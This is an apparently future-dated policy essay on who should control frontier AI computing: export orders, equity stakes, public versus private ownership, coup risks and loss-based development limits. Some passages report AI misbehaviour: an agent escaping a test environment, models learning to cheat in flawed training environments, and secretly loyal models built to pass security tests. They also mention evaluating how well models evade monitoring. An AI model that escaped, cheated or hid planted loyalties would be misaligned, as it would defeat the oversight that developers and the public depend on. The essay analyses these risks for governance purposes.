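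The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This rule probably covers a foreign engineer who works directly with a model's weights. An ordinary user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

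A foreign company can collect a huge number of a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Commerce could cite this in reply, but Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as an export. Likewise, export law does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct its source code.

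Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis for the order. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain". That view seems stronger, because the letter applied to the models as a whole rather than to particular answers.

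A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

#### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In late June it dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, Tech Policy Press reports. This restored access to Mythos for about 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

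In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). These conditions may matter more than the 18 days, because they give officials a say over models that Anthropic has not built yet.

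The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where officials can control a physical object. That is a good objection to controls on models that anyone can download, but Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and it could switch off access in an evening. The order worked quickly because users far away depended on hardware that one American company operated, and the chips are easy to govern for the same reason.

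The order did not stop Anthropic from using its chips to train other models, but it probably slowed the company's work on Fable and Mythos, since foreign employees lost access as well. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may have included some of the people best able to fix the safeguards.

### Review before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary review of new frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, assesses the risks of frontier models.

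A president can tell federal agencies to set up such a review but needs a law to make companies take part. The order has no penalty for refusing. When a member of Congress asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Few developers are therefore likely to skip the review, since doing so risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

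That June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not quite "optimal". Taking part in tests does not guarantee that the government will accept a release. Anthropic had worked with American officials and others for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, but still received the order soon after launch.

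Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, criticised the use of private letters instead of general rules that would treat every company alike. Kessler expects more rules on releasing models, but doubts that more regulation always improves security. Companies currently have no published standard for how safe a model must be to avoid an order.

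The review also comes late in a model's development. A developer can train a model and use it internally for months before planning a release. A government worried about the training itself would have to act earlier, for instance by bringing back the 2023 reporting rule.

### Shares in companies

Governments can also buy influence. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the American company Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants, mostly from a 2022 law meant to revive domestic chipmaking. A month earlier, the Defense Department had agreed to buy about 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Neither company owns much AI compute, but Intel makes chips, and rare earths are used in electronics and weapons.

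A large stake in a company may give a government little control over it. The US government has a stake in Intel but no seat on its board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In US Steel, by contrast, it has a single "golden share" that gives it no part of the profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. It got that share in June 2025 as a condition for approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel.

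In June 2026 news outlets reported talks about a federal stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further with a bill for a 50% tax that companies would pay in stock. The government's control under either plan would depend on the shares' voting rights. Non-voting shares, like those Meta plans to sell, would give the government no say in what a company trains, however many it owned.

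Even voting shares would usually let the government choose directors, but not decide which training runs go ahead. Cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a stake in either developer would not give the government control of those chips. For that, it would need shares in Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where even a small percentage would cost far more than the Intel stake. A golden share would be cheaper and could include a veto over particular uses of compute, but it would require the company's agreement or a law passed by Congress.

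### States with neither the chips nor their owners

A country with no large AI data centres and no major cloud company has few of these options. When Anthropic switched off Fable, users around the world lost access because of a dispute that did not involve their own governments. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. Contracts would have been little help to customers abroad, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised them.

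Such a country can still decide what companies may sell to its people, even without power over the chips. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data and adding an age check.

A regulator in a poorer or smaller country would have less success, because a company could leave, and local users might lose more than the company did. Countries can avoid this problem by making rules together. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of a recent frontier run, and fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. The law gives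 a small member state far more influence than it could have alone. But it mainly affects models that reach the European market, so a developer could keep training a model and sell it elsewhere.

A government can also download an openly released model. Once it has the weights, no foreign order can remove them, and it needs far fewer chips to run a model for its civil servants than to train one. It would still have to buy or rent those chips from abroad and depend on the original developer for better versions.

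A few countries have influence because they supply something that chip makers need. The Netherlands has no frontier developer and little AI compute compared with the United States, but ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its most advanced chipmaking machines. The government has not allowed ASML to export any of them to China since 2019, partly because of American pressure. Most countries have no such company, and they would usually need an American licence or a supplier in China to buy enough chips for a large data centre of their own.

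## Whether companies or states should hold the most powerful computing

Most arguments about who should hold the most powerful computing start from one of two worries. One is that the public cannot vote out a company's managers, although companies compete with one another and can refuse a government's requests. The other is that a government, which already commands an army, might become much harder for voters to remove if it also had the strongest AI. OpenAI uses more of this computing than any other company. Futurism reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental work), though he did not expect this to happen.

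### The case for private owners

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that public ownership of AI companies would hold back innovation. He reasons that nobody knows in advance which AI designs, products or companies will turn out best. Competing companies find out by trying, and those that guess wrong lose their investors' money. In his view, a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and its officials would choose partly for political reasons. He also rejects "soft" nationalisation, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, and sees a danger to free speech in any government control of information technology.

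The record on speed mostly supports this. xAI got its first Memphis data centre running in 122 days, while the Energy Department's Equinox was due in the first half of 2026 but is still being planned.

A private owner can also check the state. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, whereas the head of a government laboratory would have had to obey or resign. But the Pentagon had large AI deals with four other companies within months. One company's refusal constrains a government only if the others refuse too, or if the government badly needs that company's model.

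Critics can answer that the AI industry has too little competition for Thierer's argument to hold. Five companies own 71% of the compute, and a newcomer with a better idea usually has to rent from one of them to test it at full scale. Still, five rivals will try more approaches than one ministry would, and newcomers sometimes succeed. xAI, founded in 2023, was among the five largest developers by the end of 2025, although it was backed by the world's richest man.

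Thierer also counts faster progress as a benefit, but the people making that progress now doubt that it is one. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for frontier AI to be regulated soon, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If AI is advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe, the speed of private companies is a drawback. Thierer argues that general regulation and broad taxes can deal with such problems while companies keep ownership. That could work, but only if regulators can find out what the owners are doing.

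### What researchers and governments can no longer see

Only a few companies can afford the hardware to train a frontier model, so they decide who may use the strongest models and on what terms. Their managers answer to shareholders, and most of the people affected have no say. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this "private governance". Marciniak argues that the danger to people's rights is greatest when they need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have nobody to appeal to. Marciniak does not object to large companies as such.

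European law protects people better against public bodies than against companies. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it does not let people challenge every business decision directly. A researcher shut out of an EU-owned supercomputer might therefore have a claim under the Charter, while one shut out by an American cloud company would have to rely on the contract or on more specific laws, such as the AI Act.

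Academic researchers have already lost much of their access. Marciniak cites a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that unequal access to compute threatens academics' contribution to AI and their ability to scrutinise it. A university group can study small models, but it cannot repeat a frontier training run to check a company's claims about it. Public machines are also falling further behind company-owned ones. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows 1.4-fold a year, or almost sixfold in five years.

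Companies help universities by giving them free computing. But a researcher who depends on a company's computing may avoid questions the company would dislike, and may be unable to publish results that others can reproduce.

Governments have a similar problem with models that companies keep for their own use. A company might use such models to analyze intelligence or build cyberweapons, work that states used to do, and no parliament would oversee it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could take on this work gradually, without anyone planning it, if governments came to depend on a company's AI for their most important operations.

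Defenders of private ownership can reply that outsiders need access to the models, which the law could give them without changing who owns the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less access than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A legal right of access would probably work better than a promise. Researchers would still need some hardware that no AI company controls, but a public machine of 100 megawatts would be enough for many experiments.

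### The case for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the US government should take the AI companies without paying for them. He writes that AI may be as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, as some of the people building it say. In his view, the few men who control it have shown that they can't be trusted, and the public cannot check whether their warnings are true or just advertising. He concludes that the state should take this power because, in a democracy, power on that scale belongs to the people.

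Ackerman's evidence is uneven. He objects that a bill Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, and he takes this to permit any lesser harm. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with AI legislation. Ackerman's point about the public's ignorance is stronger, because people outside the companies can hardly tell whether an employee who predicts human extinction is right.

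A government takeover would face large legal obstacles. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. There is a practical problem too, since a government that took over only OpenAI and Anthropic would get their models, staff and rental contracts, but almost none of the chips they use.

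Senator Bernie Sanders argues mainly that if AI replaces workers, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies. He therefore proposes a tax paid in stock that would give the public half ownership of the large ones. His premise has some support, since higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Marciniak notes that the result depends on taxes, competition between companies and workers' bargaining power, as well as on who owns the technology.

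An ordinary tax on profits, which Thierer prefers, could also give the public part of the gains. It would raise cash, whereas shares do so only when the company pays dividends or the state sells them. One advantage of shares is that the public would gain from a rise in the company's value even if the company reported no taxable profit. But shares also give the government a reason to regulate the company lightly. If a new safety rule reduced the company's value by $10 billion, a state that owned half of it would lose $5 billion.

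### An army and the strongest AI under one government

Governments rely on soldiers, police and intelligence officers to stay in power. These people come from the population and can refuse orders, so a government that harms the public too much risks losing their support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could weaken this check. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government do the same work with fewer people, and it might be able to predict protests and break them up before they had any effect.

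A government does not need to own the compute to use AI for mass surveillance, because it can buy AI from companies. But if it owned all the frontier compute, there would be no outside supplier that could refuse to help. Advocates of public ownership can point out that democracies have kept nuclear weapons under civilian control for 80 years, and that a law against mass surveillance would protect people better than a company's terms of service. That is true while courts and legislatures can enforce the law. If a government stopped obeying them, it would help if someone else owned some of the compute.

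Public ownership would also make foreign customers less willing to rely on American AI. A German hospital that uses an American model already risks losing access, as users around the world did when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But a private supplier at least wants to keep the hospital's business and can challenge such an order in court. If the US government owned the model, the hospital would be handing patients' records to a foreign state. Many customers would presumably leave, and the government would lose part of the income meant to benefit the public.

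### How a few people could seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse or change sides. AI that was better than the best human experts at planning, designing weapons and breaking into computers could replace many of these helpers.

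A small group could use AI to seize power in three ways. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, then sell the army robots that run on it and pass every security test. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to gain power step by step until they were ready for a coup.

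Compute matters to all three because the number of AI workers that can run at once depends on the number of chips. Someone who secretly took over a large cluster for a few weeks would have something like a staff of thousands who would not leak information to the press.

The people most likely to plot a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, according to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the research institute where the three authors work. A company's chief executive would first need to get his AI systems into the armed forces because he has no troops of his own, while a president who already has troops would need a developer's help, or at least its models. A single national AI project would solve the president's problem, and supplying all of an army's AI would solve most of the company's. Altman, who would be among the suspects as the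 leader of a frontier AI project, warned in September 2026 that power might concentrate in one person or company, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

The argument depends on AI that does not exist yet, at least outside computing and mathematics. The leaders of a coup would also have to hold territory and keep millions of people working, and robots are still far from able to replace an infantry battalion. But secret loyalties would be most useful to someone who planted them early, before armies relied on AI, so it makes sense to look for them now.

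Giving everyone the same AI would not remove the risk of a coup either. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that as abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, a small group with little expertise could attack power grids or communications at a critical moment. A coup might then need fewer people, even if no one had a monopoly on AI.

### Which safeguards depend on the owner

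Davidson and colleagues recommend several safeguards to AI developers and governments. Most would be useful whoever owned the compute, but two would be much weaker if the state owned all of it.

| Safeguard | Does it matter who owns the compute? |
|---|---|
| Rules against misuse by a project's own leaders | Little; somebody the leaders cannot dismiss has to enforce them either way |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Somewhat; the tests are the same, but a state can classify its models and keep auditors out |
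| Sharing the strongest models with several institutions | Little; a law or contract can require it |
| Principles for the government's own use of AI | Somewhat; a private supplier can also refuse to help break them |
| Government oversight of frontier projects | A lot; a state that owned the project would be inspecting itself |
| Buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers | A lot; this is impossible if one owner has all the compute |

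Legislatures and courts could still oversee a state project from outside, because they are separate from the executive. They would need their own technical staff with security clearances. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the project's own reports.

Even when companies own the computing, AI suppliers may be less independent of each other than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. An army that bought AI from both developers could lose both services at once if they ran on the same cloud company's chips. A government that wants independent suppliers should therefore ask them whose hardware they use.

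### Are a few owners safer than many?

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that company leaders disagree about whether powerful AI is safer when many people have it or when a few people contain it. Both sides can be right about different dangers, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose every owner of frontier compute has a 2% chance each year of badly misusing it, independently of the others. If one owner holds all the compute, the chance of misuse is 2%. If five owners hold a fifth each, the chance that at least one misuses its share is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. In both cases, an average of 2% of the compute is misused each year, so the number of owners affects the expected damage only if damage is not proportional to the amount of compute misused.

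A fifth of the world's compute might be enough to design a dangerous virus or a devastating cyberattack. The risk of such misuse rises with the number of owners, from one to five to fifty, when it reaches 64% a year. But dividing the compute among five owners would make a coup harder, because the plotters have to overpower everyone else. An owner with a fifth of the compute would face four others with the rest, while a sole owner would face nobody of comparable strength.

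In practice the owners' risks are not independent, because the owners buy chips from the same few designers and compete for the same customers. A flaw in a chip they all use or a price war could affect all of them, so having five owners is less of a safeguard than the calculation suggests.

Regulators also find it easier to deal with a few companies than with many. Seven companies signed the electricity pledge of March 2026 together, and inspectors could visit every site large enough for frontier training. But a government may come to depend on the companies it is meant to control, as the National Security Agency came to depend on Anthropic.

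By this calculation, a few separate owners would be better than one owner or hundreds. There are few enough owners today, but their independence is questionable because they rent from, invest in and supply one another.

### Joint projects and coalitions

States could also hold the most powerful computing jointly. A joint project would spread the cost, and its members would have less reason to race each other. A partial precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous atomic facilities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country ahead in AI would probably want similar terms.

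The main objection to a single world project is that it would concentrate power completely. The country hosting the data centre could also seize it. The members could reduce this danger by dividing the chips among several countries and requiring each host's consent to a training run. Each host could then stop a run, and none could easily complete one alone. But training would be slower because the chips would be far apart, and members would have to agree on every use. Europe's JUPITER, which the EU and Germany paid for together, shows that states can share a supercomputer, though it is tiny compared with a frontier site and isn't expected to give its owners a decisive military advantage.

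States can agree on limits to AI without jointly owning the computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Members would cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and check what the chips are used for. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI applications. The proposal is designed for members that do not trust each other, so much of it concerns verification.

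The proposal acknowledges that a cap on operations gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The reporting rule that President Biden introduced in 2023 would therefore not have covered most of them. Any treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

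Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want democracies to form a coalition to build more compute. They argue that the countries hosting data centres will shape how people use AI, and that authoritarian governments would use it for repression. Such governments also tend to hide their failures, which would make a catastrophic accident more likely if they led. No democracy can build enough alone, so the three want democracies to combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains. Companies would still own most of the hardware.

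The partners would be very unequal. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI data centres when the three wrote, and the American members would bring nearly all the cloud companies. South Korea does have some bargaining power, because two of the three main makers of AI memory are Korean. A coalition built to stay ahead of China would also find it harder to slow down, and it would do nothing to stop a coup inside one of its members.

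### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Neither companies nor states have yet agreed to slow AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that does so alone loses customers to the rest. OpenAI says it suffered such a loss in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

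On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss over N tokens is

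loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions. On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, the company's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these figures.

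In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects models to gain further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI could start making fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up. He therefore wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until they can monitor models better, for example with a method that replaces reading their written reasoning.

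Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss cannot be avoided by finding a more efficient way to train. But only someone with access to the model can measure its loss, while a cloud company or a government can estimate from outside how much compute a training run uses.

Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks the parts that would make it enforceable. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

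### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

Most importantly, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success. This can greatly improve its abilities without changing the loss of the pretrained model. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal score for general ability.

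| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not capture reasoning skills, but the table shows how large that gap can be.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as good. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model can learn to cheat if an environment accidentally rewards cheating.

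A limit on loss would at most halve the speed of AI progress, if a finding about open models also holds for closed ones. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their ability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35–75%. The limit might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict. Halving the speed would still give safety researchers twice as long, so Kaplan's objection is a good reason to add other measures to the limit rather than drop it.

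Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies and requiring a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day delay that exempts safety and security research, and it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

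Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay. The company did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its autumn share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. So the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends, and its managers have answered to public shareholders since November. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

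A state that owned the compute would not have shareholders pressing it to keep developing AI, but it would still be under pressure from competition with other states. Amodei opposes a complete pause in AI development partly because authoritarian countries might use the pause to get ahead, and military leaders would make the same argument against pausing a government project.

The companies that own the chips could help check such promises. Amazon runs New Carlisle for Anthropic and would probably notice whether a job on hundreds of thousands of chips began in November or January. It would find it much harder to tell whether a smaller job was exempt safety research or work on a stronger model. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, so it would have a conflict of interest as an inspector.
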